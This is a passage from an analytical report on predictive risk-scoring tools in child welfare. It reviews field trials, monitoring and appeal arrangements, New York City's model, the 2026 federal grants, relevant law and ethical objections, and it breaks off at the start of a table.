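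State law ruled out a direct test of whether the county would have done better still by following the score, because some allegations require an investigation whatever the score and others do not permit one. Grimon and Mills instead simulated a rule that investigates the 30% of children with the highest scores. They tried a range of assumptions about how much a visit would have helped children whom the teams had screened out. They also assumed that omitting visits the teams had made would not have increased harm to any child, which favours the rule.

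Under realistic assumptions, teams with the tool did slightly better than the rule, but the difference was within the margin of error. This result is too weak to support the claim in the paper's abstract that people and algorithm together would outperform automation. There is clearer evidence that the rule would have sent investigators to significantly more Hispanic and low-income children than the teams chose without the tool. There was no sign that the rule would have reduced harm more.

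A softer rule, such as Allegheny's default for high scores, might not have added much either. Among children with a score of 20 whom teams did not investigate, later harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average in the control group, but only 0.1 above when teams could see the score (p = 0.070). Teams that could see the score had already found many of the children a compulsory visit would have reached.

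### The Douglas County trial

Fitzpatrick, Sadowski and Wildeman ran an earlier trial of a similar tool in Douglas County, also in Colorado. They randomised by team and day, so on some days a team could see the scores for every referral it discussed, and on others it could see none.

This works well for measuring the decision made that day but badly for measuring what happens to children later, because each new referral puts the family through a new draw. If half of all team-days have scores, a family with one referral has a 50% chance of a scored discussion, and a family with three has a chance of 1 − 0.5³, or about 88%, of at least one. Families with repeated referrals have the most at stake, and after a year few of them would still be without a scored discussion. The Colorado trial described above avoided this problem by fixing each household's status at the start.

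The pandemic also disrupted the Douglas trial. According to Grimon and Mills, Fitzpatrick and colleagues found slightly shorter discussions and some change in investigation rates, but the trial lacked the statistical power to detect effects on children. Eiermann and colleagues, who include all three of the trial's researchers, add that workers who could see the scores became slightly more likely to investigate high-risk referrals, with no matching change for low-risk ones. They suggest that workers may worry more about missing a child in danger than about making an unnecessary visit. A tool with this effect increases the number of investigations and could look protective in a trial that measures only missed cases.

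### What the teams said

The Douglas trial also produced an unusual record of how workers talk about scores. The county filmed 52 team meetings, and Eiermann and colleagues transcribed the 41 usable recordings, which covered 207 referrals. Teams spent an average of about 12 minutes on each referral, and only some teams had access to the tool.

When a score matched the decision a team had already reached, the workers noted the agreement and moved on. They paid attention to very high and very low scores but dismissed those in the middle. One worker called a 12 "a very neutral number". Another team, unsure about a complicated referral, thought its score of 8 was inconclusive too, although an 8 meant a chance of removal below 5%. The percentage was on the screen, but the teams never discussed it. An agency could probably prevent this mistake by displaying the percentage more prominently than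 the score, or by dropping the 20-point scale.

When a score contradicted the team's view, the workers usually looked for a fault in the tool. They argued that it gave too much weight to old events or to alcohol, or that it could not take account of the family's present situation. Some of these criticisms were correct. The model did not use the current allegation, and one team declined to investigate a child who scored 19 because the agency had already looked into the concerns behind the family's record. But workers also guessed at how the tool worked. Even after three hours of training, they assumed that a parent's criminal record would raise the score, although the model did not use it.

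A high score changed the decision in only two cases. In one, the team had decided not to investigate an allegation of physical abuse that lacked important details. After seeing a score of 16, a worker asked colleagues to reconsider some unexplained cuts. In the other, a team had screened out an allegation of sexual abuse because the child already had an open referral. After seeing a score of 20, a worker alerted the colleagues handling that referral and proposed a single investigation. In both cases the score led the team to look again at facts they already had.

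Eiermann and colleagues found no significant association between scores and decisions across the transcripts. This is weak evidence that the scores had no influence, because the sample was small, the tool was new, and the workers knew researchers were watching. In the other Colorado county, scores also had almost no relationship with investigation rates, yet children there seem to have fared better.

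The two counties may have differed because their teams saw the score at different times. In Douglas County, workers had instructions to reach a view before looking at the score. In the larger trial, they looked after hearing the caller's account and before their main discussion. A score seen after a provisional decision can only confirm or challenge it, while one seen earlier can influence which questions people ask. Looking late also protects workers from being swayed by a bad score. Neither trial varied the timing, so this explanation is untested.

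### Evidence from places without a trial

Most agencies introduce a tool for everyone at once, so researchers have to find a comparison in how it was introduced. Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, studied a large county in the western United States where, because of a technical limitation, the software could display scores in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones. They compared how decisions changed in the two sets of meetings, using about 130,000 records of children in referrals from 2020 to 2023.

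When teams had the score, they investigated fewer low-risk referrals and sent more families to the less intrusive of two tracks. Decisions about higher-risk referrals did not change. The effects were small and faded after the first months. This design can separate the tool's effect from changes that affect the whole county, such as a new law, but its results would be misleading if something else had changed only in the mornings. Because the effects faded, an agency that tests a tool for three months could measure little more than the effect of its novelty. Vaithianathan led the development of many of these tools, which makes the modest findings somewhat more credible.

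Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince's Stanford evaluation, commissioned by Allegheny County, compared the periods before and after the first version of the AFST came into use. Allegheny County DHS's *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) reports that the tool increased the share of investigated children who turned out to need further help. The researchers counted a child as needing help if the agency opened a case or, failing that, someone reported the child again within 60 days. The investigators did not know the scores, so a high score could not have prompted them to open a case.

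However, new referrals did not fall overall among children whom screeners decided not to investigate. If the tool had helped screeners recognise safe families, these children should have been referred again less often. But new referrals are a poor measure of harm, so this result does not show whether the tool helped. A comparison over time also cannot separate the tool's effects from those of other changes made in the same period. The county had changed its rules on mandatory visits for young children, and the rate of new referrals changed only among children aged four to six, the ages those rules affected.

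A fault in the Allegheny software, which displayed wrongly calculated scores for some referrals, allowed a more specific test. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) used it to examine whether screeners noticed the errors, and returned to the question in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2022). They compared the displayed score with the score the model should have produced. Screeners were more likely to depart from the displayed score when it was wrong, even though nobody had told them about the fault.

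This is good evidence that screeners did not simply follow the score. They could also see the allegation and the family's records, which could contradict a score based on faulty inputs. They would not necessarily catch every kind of error, though. If a model gives too much weight to an old jail record, a screener who sees the same record may do so too. The screeners' response to the fault also doesn't show whether overriding a correct score helps or harms a child.

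The ability to catch mistakes may depend on which workers use the tool. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022), a study of hotline screening, reports that less experienced workers' decisions were closer to the scores than those of senior colleagues who had made such decisions before the tool existed. Senior workers were also far more likely to investigate at any given score. The difference could reflect the kind of person who stays in the job as well as experience. Child welfare agencies lose staff quickly, so within a few years most screeners may never have worked without a score. A trial among experienced staff might then be a poor guide to how their replacements will use the tool.

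### Tools used during investigations

The studies above concern whom to visit, whereas Eiermann examined tools that agencies use after an investigation has begun. The data covered 1,028,074 reports from 121 counties in eight states. Nearly all of these counties used Rapid Safety Feedback, the tool that Illinois dropped. It flagged children whose predicted chance of another maltreatment finding within 12 months was above 50%. A flag commonly led the caseworker to re-examine the evidence and a supervisor to review the file, so the study measures the combined effect of the score and these extra reviews.

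Eiermann compared the year after each county adopted its tool with the year before, matching each child to similar children in the same county. The share of investigations that ended in a finding of maltreatment fell by 0.8 percentage points, from around 20%, but rose by 2.1 points among the tenth of children at highest risk. Eiermann estimated each child's risk with a separate model because the tools' own scores were secret.

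These figures are consistent with caseworkers shifting their attention towards children at high risk, but they are not fully consistent with each other. The estimates for the ten risk groups average to a slight rise, while the overall estimate is a fall. Eiermann matched children separately within each group, which may explain the difference, but the difference still makes the overall fall less certain. The results by race are also unstable. Findings fell by 0.8 points among Black children in the main analysis, but did not fall when Eiermann left out the months closest to the adoption date.

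Later confirmed maltreatment, which the tools should have reduced, rose by 1.3 points. Eiermann reran the analysis as if every county had adopted its tool a year earlier and found the same rise, so confirmed maltreatment was probably increasing anyway. The study therefore gives no reason to think that the tools prevented maltreatment, but it doesn't show that they caused any.

The study was large enough to show that results differed between places, and poverty, population and workload could not explain the differences. Its weakness is that a fall in findings could mean either that caseworkers wrongly accused fewer parents or that they missed more children in danger, and administrative records can't distinguish the two. Eiermann also had to leave out foster care because the federal data did not reliably link placements to particular investigations.

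### Removal and longer stays in care

*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a more recent trial that does measure foster care. It covered 4,752 child referrals over 14 months in Northampton County, Pennsylvania. A random draw determined whether supervisors, who decide which cases need closer scrutiny, received a score alongside the usual records. Access to the score increased foster-care placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk and changed little for the others. It also reduced later referrals for maltreatment. The researchers found no evidence that it widened racial gaps.

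This is the strongest sign so far that a score can affect whether a child stays at home, which makes errors much more harmful than in a trial of screening. It is less clear whether the extra placements helped the children. A fall in later referrals may mean that they were safer, but it may also partly reflect that children in foster care no longer live with the parents whom someone might have reported. To tell the difference, researchers would need to follow the children's health, schooling and stability for years, including after they went home. The answer would also depend on the quality of local foster care, as the contrast between Illinois and Michigan suggests.

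The score in Northampton helped supervisors direct their attention. Judges did not receive it as advice on whether to remove a child. None of the studies described here tested that use, or the use of a score to decide whether a child in foster care should go home or stay longer, although Eiermann lists family reunification among the decisions for which agencies can use such tools. Evidence about screening is a poor substitute for those tests. A summary of a family's history may help screeners a great deal because they have only minutes and a phone call, but a caseworker who has visited the family for a year already knows most of what it would contain.

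The trials also do not show whether a newer kind of tool would have the same effect. Grimon and Mills think it helped that the Colorado model left out the caller's account, because workers knew they had information the model lacked. If a language model also used the account, workers might have less reason to question its scores.

An agency could test a foster-care tool much as the Colorado county did. Thirty days before each planned return home, a random draw would determine whether the caseworker and supervisor see the child's score, and siblings would share a draw. The researchers would have to count harm from the planned return date, whether or not the child went home. If they counted harm only among children who had gone home, a tool that kept everyone in care would appear to have prevented all of it. They would also need to record harm in foster homes and the extra days each child spent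 in care.

Such a trial would have to be large. Suppose 10% of children suffer serious harm in the year after the planned return, and the agency hopes to reduce this to 8%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, it would need about 3,200 children in each group, or more if many are siblings. An agency with 300 planned returns a month would take 21 months to enrol both groups and another year to follow up the last children enrolled. An effect on the length of stay would probably show much sooner, so the agency might learn that the tool was keeping children in care longer before it knew whether they were any safer.

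## Who checks a tool in use, and who answers for its errors?

A trial measures how a tool worked with the families, staff and laws at the time. All of these change after launch, so an agency has to keep testing the tool for as long as it uses it.

### How a tool goes out of date

New York City's Administration for Children's Services (ACS), which investigates child abuse and neglect, has used a model since 2018 to pick investigations for extra review. Over time, ACS sent a growing share of families to a separate track, CARES, which the model did not cover. In 2025 it extended the model to those families and retrained it, partly because changes in policy and practice had altered the data. The New York City Office of Technology & Innovation reports this update in *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2026), a yearly disclosure that city law requires.

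Retraining is also risky, because the new model learns from decisions that the old one influenced. Suppose 1,000 children share a family history, and 300 of them would suffer serious harm without help. The tool flags them, the agency helps their families, and only 150 suffer harm. If developers retrain the model without accounting for the help, it will estimate the risk for such children at 15% instead of 30%. With a threshold of 20%, the tool stops flagging them, the help stops, and the number harmed rises to 300.

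Retraining can also make a model overestimate the risk in a flagged group, as in the earlier example of two neighbourhoods, because an agency that looks harder at some families finds more maltreatment among them. New York's model may have this fault. It predicts confirmed physical or sexual abuse, and an extra review can lead investigators to look harder for it. The new training data cover 2012 to 2022, including more than four years in which the earlier model was used to choose cases for review. Only about 6% of investigations are reviewed, so the overall effect is probably small, but these are the investigations with the highest scores.

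An agency can check for such distortions by hiding the scores for a small random share of households. Staff decide those cases as they did before they had the tool, and the agency learns how often high-scoring children come to harm when the score has not affected the decision. The drawback is that children in the hidden group lose the tool's benefit if it works. But staff keep some practice in working without a score, which they will need if the agency has to switch the tool off.

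### A monitoring plan

The plan below is for a hypothetical hotline that receives referrals concerning 20,000 children a year. The tool flags the 10% of children with the highest scores, and the agency hides the scores for a random 10% of households. In tests before launch, 30% of flagged children had serious harm recorded within a year. The figures are illustrative.

| What is measured | How often | Who checks | What triggers action |
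|---|---|---|---|
| Missing records, changed data fields and scores that fail to display | Daily | The agency's data staff | If a fault affects more than 1% of scores, staff stop seeing scores until developers fix it |
| Share of children flagged, and averages of the main predictors | Monthly | The agency's data staff | A change of more than a fifth since the tests leads to an inquiry. If it lasts three months, developers retrain the model |
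| Precision among high-scoring children whose scores stayed hidden | Every three months, using the latest 12 months of complete outcomes | An outside evaluator | Suspension if precision is below 22% |
| Investigations, removals and serious harm, with and without visible scores | Yearly | An outside evaluator | Suspension if removals rise and serious harm does not fall |
| False positive and false negative rates by race and income | Yearly | An outside evaluator, with a panel of parents and care leavers | Retraining if a gap exceeds five percentage points, and suspension if it remains |
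| Overrides | Monthly | Supervisors, with a yearly check by the evaluator | An inquiry if the rate doubles or halves, or differs widely between offices |
| Complaints and corrected records | Monthly | An ombudsman | If one fault affects several families, the agency rescores everyone it could have affected |
| A new law, referral form or database | When it happens | The official responsible for the tool | A new test before staff go on using the scores |

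The precision check uses a full year of cases because smaller samples produce too many false alarms. The hidden group contains about 200 high-scoring children a year, or 50 a quarter. If the tool's true precision were still 30%, a quarter's figure would fall below 22% by chance about 8% of the time. An agency that judged each quarter separately would wrongly suspend a sound tool in more than one year in four. With 200 children, the chance of a false alarm is about 0.5% at each check, and a tool whose precision had dropped to 15% would almost certainly fail.

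Results are also slow, because they cover a full year of cases and each child needs a year of follow-up. The latest complete figures are therefore for referrals made one to two years earlier. The daily and monthly checks don't measure harm, but they can catch a broken data feed or a change in the population long before either affects the precision figure.

A retrained model is a new model, so it should pass the original tests before staff see its scores. One named official should have the power to suspend the tool immediately, and should answer publicly for any decision to keep it running after it fails a check. The evaluator should report to someone other than that official.

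Staff should log cases whether they follow the score or override it. Each entry should include the score as displayed, the time the screener opened it, any earlier provisional decision, the final decision, the reason for it and the name of any supervisor who approved it. Without a record of the cases in which staff followed the score, nobody can tell how often they followed a bad one.

How often staff override the tool is hard to interpret, since a low rate could mean that the scores are good or that staff approve them without thinking. What later happens to the children is more informative. Suppose staff screen out 300 children the tool flagged in a year. If about 30% of them later suffer serious harm, the same as for flagged children in general, the overrides are no better than chance. If only 10% do, staff are probably catching the tool's mistakes. The evaluator should use hospital records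 to measure harm, because the agency hears less about families it never visited.

### What a family needs to contest a score

A family cannot challenge a score it doesn't know about. A hotline screener decides within minutes, so notice has to come afterwards, for example at the first visit or in the letter closing the case. For a foster-care extension, there is time to tell the parents and their lawyer before the hearing. The notice should name the decision, the event the model predicts, the score, and how often that event happens to children with that score.

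The family also needs the list of records behind the score, with their dates and sources. The agency would have to withhold anything that identifies the person who made the report. In a hypothetical case, a father finds a jail record on the list that belongs to another man with the same name. The agency deletes the record and reruns the model, and the score falls from 19 to 14. With the lower score, the software would no longer default to "screen in" under Allegheny's 2024 rules. The agency then has to tell everyone who acted on the first score, and correct the database that supplied the record so the error doesn't return with the next update.

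Some objections concern accurate records. In The Markup's *The NYC Algorithm Deciding Which Families Are Under Watch for Child Abuse* (2025), Jasmine Mitchell, a New York mother, said that ACS had investigated her twice and found nothing, yet she was "still in the database". Correcting errors would not help her. The agency would need a rule on whether an unfounded report may raise a score, and for how long. It should set that rule for all families instead of leaving each one to argue the point.

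An appeal should go to someone outside the original team who has the power to change the decision and who looks at the evidence about the family without seeing the score. An appeal can end an investigation or correct a family's record, though it can't undo a visit that has already happened. In removal and extension cases a judge already reviews the decision, so the parents' lawyer mainly needs to get the score and the tool's error rates in time to question them.

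Families may want to challenge low scores too. ACS also uses a model to help decide which families to consider for 100 housing vouchers. The model predicts which families will apply to a homeless shelter. This decision is assistive, so a family ranked too low may miss out on help. The model is only one of several ways to identify families for a voucher, which limits the harm.

ACS falls well short of this standard for its main model. The Markup found that the agency does not tell families, their lawyers or its own caseworkers when the model has flagged a case. Nila Natarajan of Brooklyn Defender Services, which represents parents, said that nothing in the evidence the agency hands over in court cases suggests it used such a tool. Just Tech's *Biomedical Surveillance in the Child Welfare System*, based on 36 interviews with 13 Black parents, also reports that families are unaware of the scores.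 It is reasonable to keep scores from investigators, who might otherwise go in expecting to find abuse, but that doesn't justify keeping them from the family once the investigation is over.

Private ownership can make secrecy worse, as it did with the tool that Illinois dropped. An agency can prevent this by securing the right in its contract to test the model, publish its error counts, give families and courts the inputs used in their cases, and keep the logs if the contract ends. But owning the model doesn't guarantee openness. ACS built its model without a vendor, and The Markup still had to file a public records request to get the agency's technical audit.

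### New York City's model and its critics

About ten days into an investigation, the ACS model estimates each child's chance of being the subject of a confirmed allegation of physical or sexual abuse within 24 months. The case takes the score of its highest-scoring child. A quality assurance unit can review about 3,000 of some 50,000 investigations a year, and it chooses those with the highest scores. The city describes the review as a search for gaps in routine documentation and practice. According to The Markup, a senior specialist may also direct investigators to interview relatives and other contacts, or to consult clinical experts and the agency's family court lawyers. Whether the review is assistive or punitive therefore depends on whether it uncovers danger or brings a safe family more questioning.

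The audit that The Markup obtained describes a model with 279 variables, trained on cases from 2013 and 2014. The variables include the family's neighbourhood, the mother's age, the number of siblings and the carers' mental health. The auditors, who worked for ACS, found that the model identified past cases of severe harm better than the agency's older criteria, such as having a child under one. They also warned that most of the model's flags would be wrong, because severe harm is rare, and that the data probably contained "some implicit and systemic biases".

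In 2025, EFF, a digital rights group, criticised the lack of transparency, accountability and due process, and objected to the narrow range of training years. Defector's *New York's Use Of AI For Family Policing* (2026) argues that several variables measure poverty or stand in for race, and that past contact with ACS counts against a parent even if the agency found nothing. The article gives the training years as 2013 and 2014, which the city's March 2026 disclosure had already superseded. But the disclosure does not list the new model's variables, so outsiders can't tell whether neighbourhood or the mother's age still affects the score.

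Marisa Kaufman, a spokesperson for ACS, told The Markup that no predictive tool is entirely free from bias. She said that the agency audits the model to compare its performance across racial groups, and that staff, never a machine, decide about interventions. This is a fair answer about removals but a weaker one about the reviews, because the people working on a case don't see the score and so can't question why the model picked that family.

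Kaufman also said that ACS had not studied how the reviews affect what happens to families, and that designing an experiment to find out was not feasible. A lottery would make it feasible. ACS could review the 2,000 highest-scoring cases as it does now, and draw lots among the next 2,000 for the remaining 1,000 places. This would keep the total at 3,000 reviews a year and create two comparable groups of 1,000, one reviewed and one not. A foster-care trial would need the 3,200 cases per group calculated earlier, which would take a little over three years of lotteries. That is slow, but ACS has already used the model for eight years. ACS would have to measure harm from hospital records rather than confirmed findings, since a review can itself increase the number of confirmed findings.

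The test of the retrained model has weaknesses too. ACS trained it on about 815,000 observations and tested it on another 205,000 from the same years, so the test can't measure how well it works on newer cases. For two of its other models, ACS states that no family appears in both the training and the test data. It doesn't state this for the retrained model, so siblings may be split between the two sets, the kind of leakage that inflated Allegheny's first results. The disclosure gives no precision, recall or error rates for any ACS model.

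### The 2026 federal grants

The federal government is now paying for more of these tools. The Administration for Children and Families' *Modernizing Child Welfare Technologies and Tools* (2026), an issue brief from the federal body that funds child welfare, recommends predictive models as more accurate and consistent than the forms most agencies use. Its *Predictive Analytics in Child Welfare Demonstration Grants* (2026) sets out the conditions for $6 million in grants, offered in May 2026 for about ten three-year projects worth $400,000 to $600,000 each. Only state, territorial and tribal agencies could apply.

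| Subject | What applicants must do | What the notice leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Plan how to measure activities, outcomes and data quality, and how to use the results. State the share of the budget for evaluation | Whether to have a comparison group, which errors to count and how much to spend |
| Monitoring | Monitor the model continuously, recalibrate it, review its risk thresholds and consider "clinical overrides" | What result should lead to retraining or suspension |
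| Governance | Set up or strengthen structures for data, staffing and governance | Whether anyone independent of the agency takes part |
| Families and community | Involve them in design and oversight, with a focus on transparency | Whether families learn that a score was used, and whether they can appeal |

Reviewers could award up to 120 points, including 40 for organisational capacity and 10 for evaluation. Applicants could also earn a 10-point bonus for joining "A Home for Every Child", a federal initiative to have at least one foster home available for each child who needs one. Testing and validation also counted towards the 25 points for the applicant's approach, and applicants proposing research had to state their expected results in advance, which is a modest form of pre-specification. Federal staff must approve each project's plans before the agency carries them out, and grantees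 report on progress twice a year, so strict staff could require much more than the notice does.

The notice required applicants to show experience with bias mitigation and equity, but it bars them from spending the money on research related to diversity, equity and inclusion. It does not make clear whether comparing error rates between racial groups would count as such research. An agency that skipped the comparison to be safe could not find out whether its tool makes more mistakes about Black families.

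The federal grants for testing predictive analytics in child welfare went to Indiana, Missouri, Nebraska, New Jersey, North Carolina, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas, the District of Columbia and the Muscogee (Creek) Nation, chosen from 21 applications, according to StateScoop's *ACF awards $6M for testing predictive analytics in 10 child welfare jurisdictions*. Alex Adams, the federal official in charge, said all the projects focus on "decision support, not decision making". His agency plans to track the projects alongside data from A Home for Every Child. The ratio of foster homes to children in foster care is a poor test of a risk tool, because it also improves when an agency leaves more children in dangerous homes.

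The Indiana Department of Child Services' *DCS to receive grant from ACF* (2026) lists five planned activities, including "evaluating outcomes". The list repeats the aims in the Administration for Children and Families' *ACF Announces $6 Million for States to Pilot Predictive Analytics* (2026) almost word for word, so it does not show what Indiana will measure. Focal News' *Indiana DCS Launches Pilot to Match Foster Children Using Algorithm* (2026) reports that the state will build a tool that uses patterns from successful placements to match foster children with families, and that staff will be able to override its matches. The need is urgent, since 228 children spent more than 23 hours in an agency office in 2025 for lack of a home. But Indiana's records can only show the outcomes of the matches that staff made.

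Nebraska's project is closer to the most serious decisions. *Nebraska Selected for Federal Grant to Advance Predictive Analytics in Child Welfare* (2026), from the Nebraska Department of Health and Human Services, lists reunification among the decisions the tool will support. The tool may therefore influence how long children stay in care, a use that no trial has yet tested. Nebraska plans to build the tool itself, which should make it easier for outsiders to inspect, and promises a governance framework and an evaluation.

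The projects began on 30 September 2026, but other states don't have to wait for their results. Adams pointed out that any state can already claim back half of its qualifying costs for such models from the federal government. Idaho planned to start a pilot in January 2026 and go statewide in March, according to StateScoop's *Why don’t more child welfare agencies use predictive risk models?*. A two-month pilot is far too short to show whether children are safer, though it can reveal software faults.

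### What the law requires

No general federal law requires a state or county to test a child welfare model before using it. In April 2025 the White House budget office told federal agencies to test "high-impact" AI before use, monitor it and give people a way to appeal. That guidance covers systems the agencies themselves use, so it doesn't bind a county hotline. Civil rights law does apply to counties, and the Justice Department was reportedly examining Allegheny's tool in 2023 (Route Fifty, *HHS wants states to use more predictive analytics in child welfare*, 2026), but such an inquiry comes after a tool has already affected families.

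State laws on automated decisions mostly target areas other than child protection. Colorado's 2024 act covered "consequential" decisions in areas such as jobs, housing and essential government services, but did not name child protection. It applied to developers and users "doing business" in the state, a phrase that fits a software company better than a county agency. It required impact assessments, notice and a chance to appeal, but not a field trial, and legislators postponed it before it took effect. New York's proposed Digital Fairness Act would go further. The Markup reports that it would require government agencies to pass a civil rights audit before using an automated tool, and would give people notice of a decision and a way to contest it.

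New York City's existing disclosure law covers ACS but requires only a yearly description of each tool. In November 2025 the City Council unanimously passed the GUARD Act, at least the third attempt in six years to regulate the city's algorithms (City & State, 2025). *City Council Establishes New AI Oversight Office, Other AI Initiatives* (New York City Council, 2025) describes an independent office that would audit agencies' tools, investigate public complaints, and publish a list of the systems it has assessed before deployment. A companion bill requires citywide standards for fairness testing and independent evaluation. These rules would apply to ACS because it is a city agency. But its main model went into use in 2018, so it would not be assessed before deployment unless the office treated each retraining as a new launch.

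The European Union's AI Act comes closest to requiring pre-specification. Developers of a "high-risk" system must test it before use, against measures and thresholds they have defined in advance, and monitor it afterwards. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes tools that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits and services, but it does not name child protection. A model that allocates family support might therefore qualify, while one that selects families for investigation might not. This uncertainty matters in Denmark, where developers have been working on a new version of Decision Support. The testing and monitoring duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest.

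## Is a well-tested tool therefore justified?

Suppose an agency publishes its plan before it builds a model, the tool passes a field trial, and the agency lets an outside evaluator monitor it. Some critics would still oppose using the tool, and some supporters would complain that children came to harm while the agency was testing it.

### Objections to prediction itself

Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, make the broadest objection. "Predictive optimization" is their name for using machine learning to predict an event in someone's life and then making a decision about that person based on the prediction. They found 47 examples in 387 articles, reports and web pages, and examined eight closely, including the AFST. They looked for seven flaws:

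- Accurate predictions may not lead to good decisions.
- The label may differ from what the agency cares about.
- The training data may differ from live cases.
- People's lives are hard to predict.
- Errors may fall unequally on different groups.
- People may be unable to contest a result.
- People may change their behaviour because of the tool.

For the AFST, they report concrete evidence of every flaw except the limits of prediction, for which their evidence is partial.

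Wang and colleagues argue that these flaws come from the method, so better engineering cannot remove them. They say a tool should therefore count as illegitimate until its developer shows otherwise. They also point out that the public accepts these tools because developers promise accuracy, fairness and efficiency. These promises can conflict. For example, a proper appeals process takes staff time that the tool was supposed to save.

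In child welfare, the most serious flaw is that accurate predictions may not lead to good decisions, because a score does not show what kind of help a family needs. Two children may have the same high score, one because the family is poor and the other because a parent is violent. Money or practical help might solve the first family's problem, but the score does not distinguish between the two families.

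Children seem to have fared better in the Colorado trial, which answers much of this objection. But a trial can miss changes in parents' behaviour. A mother who hears that a record of mental health care can raise her score may stop going to appointments. Parents in both groups would hear the same thing, so comparing the groups would not reveal the harm.

Wang and colleagues also accept that a flawed tool may be legitimate if every alternative, including having no system at all, would cause other serious harm. Their alternatives include simple rules that the public can understand and debate, and lotteries among people who meet a minimum standard. A lottery could fairly allocate places on a parenting programme, but using one to choose which reports of violence to investigate would be indefensible.

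In *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*, Coston, Kawakami and colleagues (2022) argue that agencies should first ask whether a model suits the decision at all. Checklists for responsible AI tend to list what developers must do before release, which takes the release for granted. Coston and colleagues set three minimum conditions. The model must predict what its designers think it predicts (validity), fit the values of the people it affects (value alignment), and give consistent results as users and circumstances change (reliability). Validity comes first, because equalising errors between racial groups achieves little if the model predicts the wrong event.

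To examine validity, an agency writes down what it ideally wants to predict, such as whether a child will suffer harm or neglect in the next year. It then lists the events in its records and considers for which families each event would fail to match that outcome. It also checks that the measure does not pick up something else. Allegheny's comparison of scores with cancer visits was a check of this kind, with mixed results. Asking these questions can stop a bad project before anyone has spent much on it. But Coston and colleagues only sketch the process and don't specify which answers should end a project, so a determined agency could complete the form and carry on.

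### Consent and the wider system

What Works for Children's Social Care, which tested models in four English authorities, also commissioned a review from the Rees Centre at Oxford and the Alan Turing Institute. For the resulting *Ethics Review of Machine Learning in Children's Social Care*, Leslie, Holmes and colleagues (2020) consulted 31 people at a round table and ten family members with experience of social care. They identify three things that could make machine learning unjustified: austerity, organisations that are not ready for it, and cycles of poverty and discrimination. If a council has cut its family support, for instance, an accurate flag may lead to an investigation but not to any help.

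Leslie and colleagues do not conclude that every use of machine learning in child welfare is wrong. They recommend consent-based practices for designing, buying and introducing models. They also recommend using data to study why families need social care.

Parents reported to a hotline have not agreed to be scored. An agency can reply that it does not need their consent to investigate, and that screeners could already look up much of the information. This reply is fair when a caller has alleged harm, but weaker when nobody has. Munro (2019), in *Predictive analytics in child protection*, explains that English law lifts confidentiality when there is concern that a child is suffering, or is likely to suffer, significant harm. Linking records to choose families for preventive services therefore raises new legal questions. Munro also lists Emily Keddell, a social work researcher in New Zealand,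 among the critics who fear that agencies will use predictions in ways that hurt families.

A tool can also do damage inside the agency. Saxena and Guha (2023), in *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare*, drew on two years of observation at one agency. Caseworkers had to collect information for algorithms, then do extra work to repair the procedures and decisions that the algorithms had disrupted. One simple tool helped because it supported the caseworkers' own decisions, but the agency had to invest heavily in the conditions for using it properly. An accuracy test would not measure these effects, and a field trial would reveal them only if the researchers planned to measure the caseworkers' time as well as the children's safety.

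Careful testing can also lend authority to a system that ought to change. A trial compares the same agency with and without a tool. If the agency investigates many families whose main problem is poverty, a tool could improve its choices and make those investigations look scientifically justified.

There is some evidence that other policies would reduce the need to choose. Rx Kids, a programme in Flint, Michigan, gives every expectant mother cash during pregnancy and the baby's infancy. Cane's *Rx Kids associated with significant reductions in infant maltreatment investigations* reports that the share of babies investigated in their first six months fell from 21.7% to 15.5% after the programme began, while allegations rose in 21 similar cities. (Cane is the programme's marketing manager, though the study appeared in a medical journal.) JTG Foundation's *Nurse home visiting program reduces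 child maltreatment and emergency care usage* describes a trial in Durham County, North Carolina, that randomly assigned 4,767 newborns to short-term nurse visits or usual care. Among 531 families followed for five years, those offered visits had fewer investigations. Gibney and Patel's *Income Support Helps Families Meet Children's Needs and Reduces Child Welfare Involvement* (2026) concludes that the evidence for income support is strongest for neglect, which accounts for most of the cases Allegheny's screeners score.

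These programmes are serious alternatives to a tool that picks families for preventive help. They do not replace a hotline tool, because someone still has to choose among incoming calls. A successful trial can justify using a tool within the present system, but not the system itself.

### The same standard for people and checklists

Supporters of prediction can point to the weaknesses of unaided judgement. Munro cites several studies in which professionals disagreed about what counts as maltreatment, which cases to investigate and when to remove a child, whether or not they had a decision aid. Nobody can check a prediction once it has led to a removal. Munro raises this as an objection to models, but it applies equally to caseworkers' predictions.

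Checklists deserve the same scrutiny as models, because they too apply one set of rules to thousands of families. Munro quotes another researcher, Gillingham, on a form that records only whether a parent uses illegal drugs. The form puts a parent who occasionally smokes marijuana after the children are asleep in the same category as one who injects heroin several times a day.

Moon, Saxena and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Predictive Algorithms in Child Welfare*, examined two widely used questionnaires at an agency in the American Midwest and trained models to predict from the scores whether children would go back to their parents. The most accurate model was right 86.4% of the time, but it identified only 16.7% of the cases in which the child did not go back. Randomly labelling a fifth of all cases as "will not go back" would have found 20% of those cases. Only 145 families had the scores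 this model used, so 16.7% may mean one family out of six. The outcome the models predicted was also the decision of caseworkers and courts, which may differ from what was safe for the child. These results are too limited to reject the questionnaires, but they are a good reason to test them properly.

Human judgement can't meet all three requirements in the way a tool can, because no screener can write down in advance how to weigh every detail of a call. An agency can still define what its screeners are trying to prevent, give the same referrals to two of them to see how often they agree, and check hospital records for the children they screen out. It is reasonable to ask more of a new tool in one respect, because an agency has to answer its hotline whether or not it adopts the tool.

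Strict standards of evidence can also have unwelcome effects. In *Evidence, the Science of Improvement, and Program Evaluation*, Alpert and Wulczyn (2026) note that US federal money for keeping children out of foster care depends on evidence that a programme works. Without that evidence, states and counties have to pay, which Alpert and Wulczyn expect to create inequities.

### A limited trial before full proof

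An agency can't prove that a tool helps children until staff have used it on real cases, so a rule that required full proof before any use would ban every tool. Allowing limited trials avoids this but has a downside. As an invented example, suppose a tool would either prevent 20 cases of serious harm a year or cause 20, and the agency thinks there is a 60% chance that it helps. The table shows the results over ten years.

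| What the agency does | If the tool helps | If the tool harms | Expected result |
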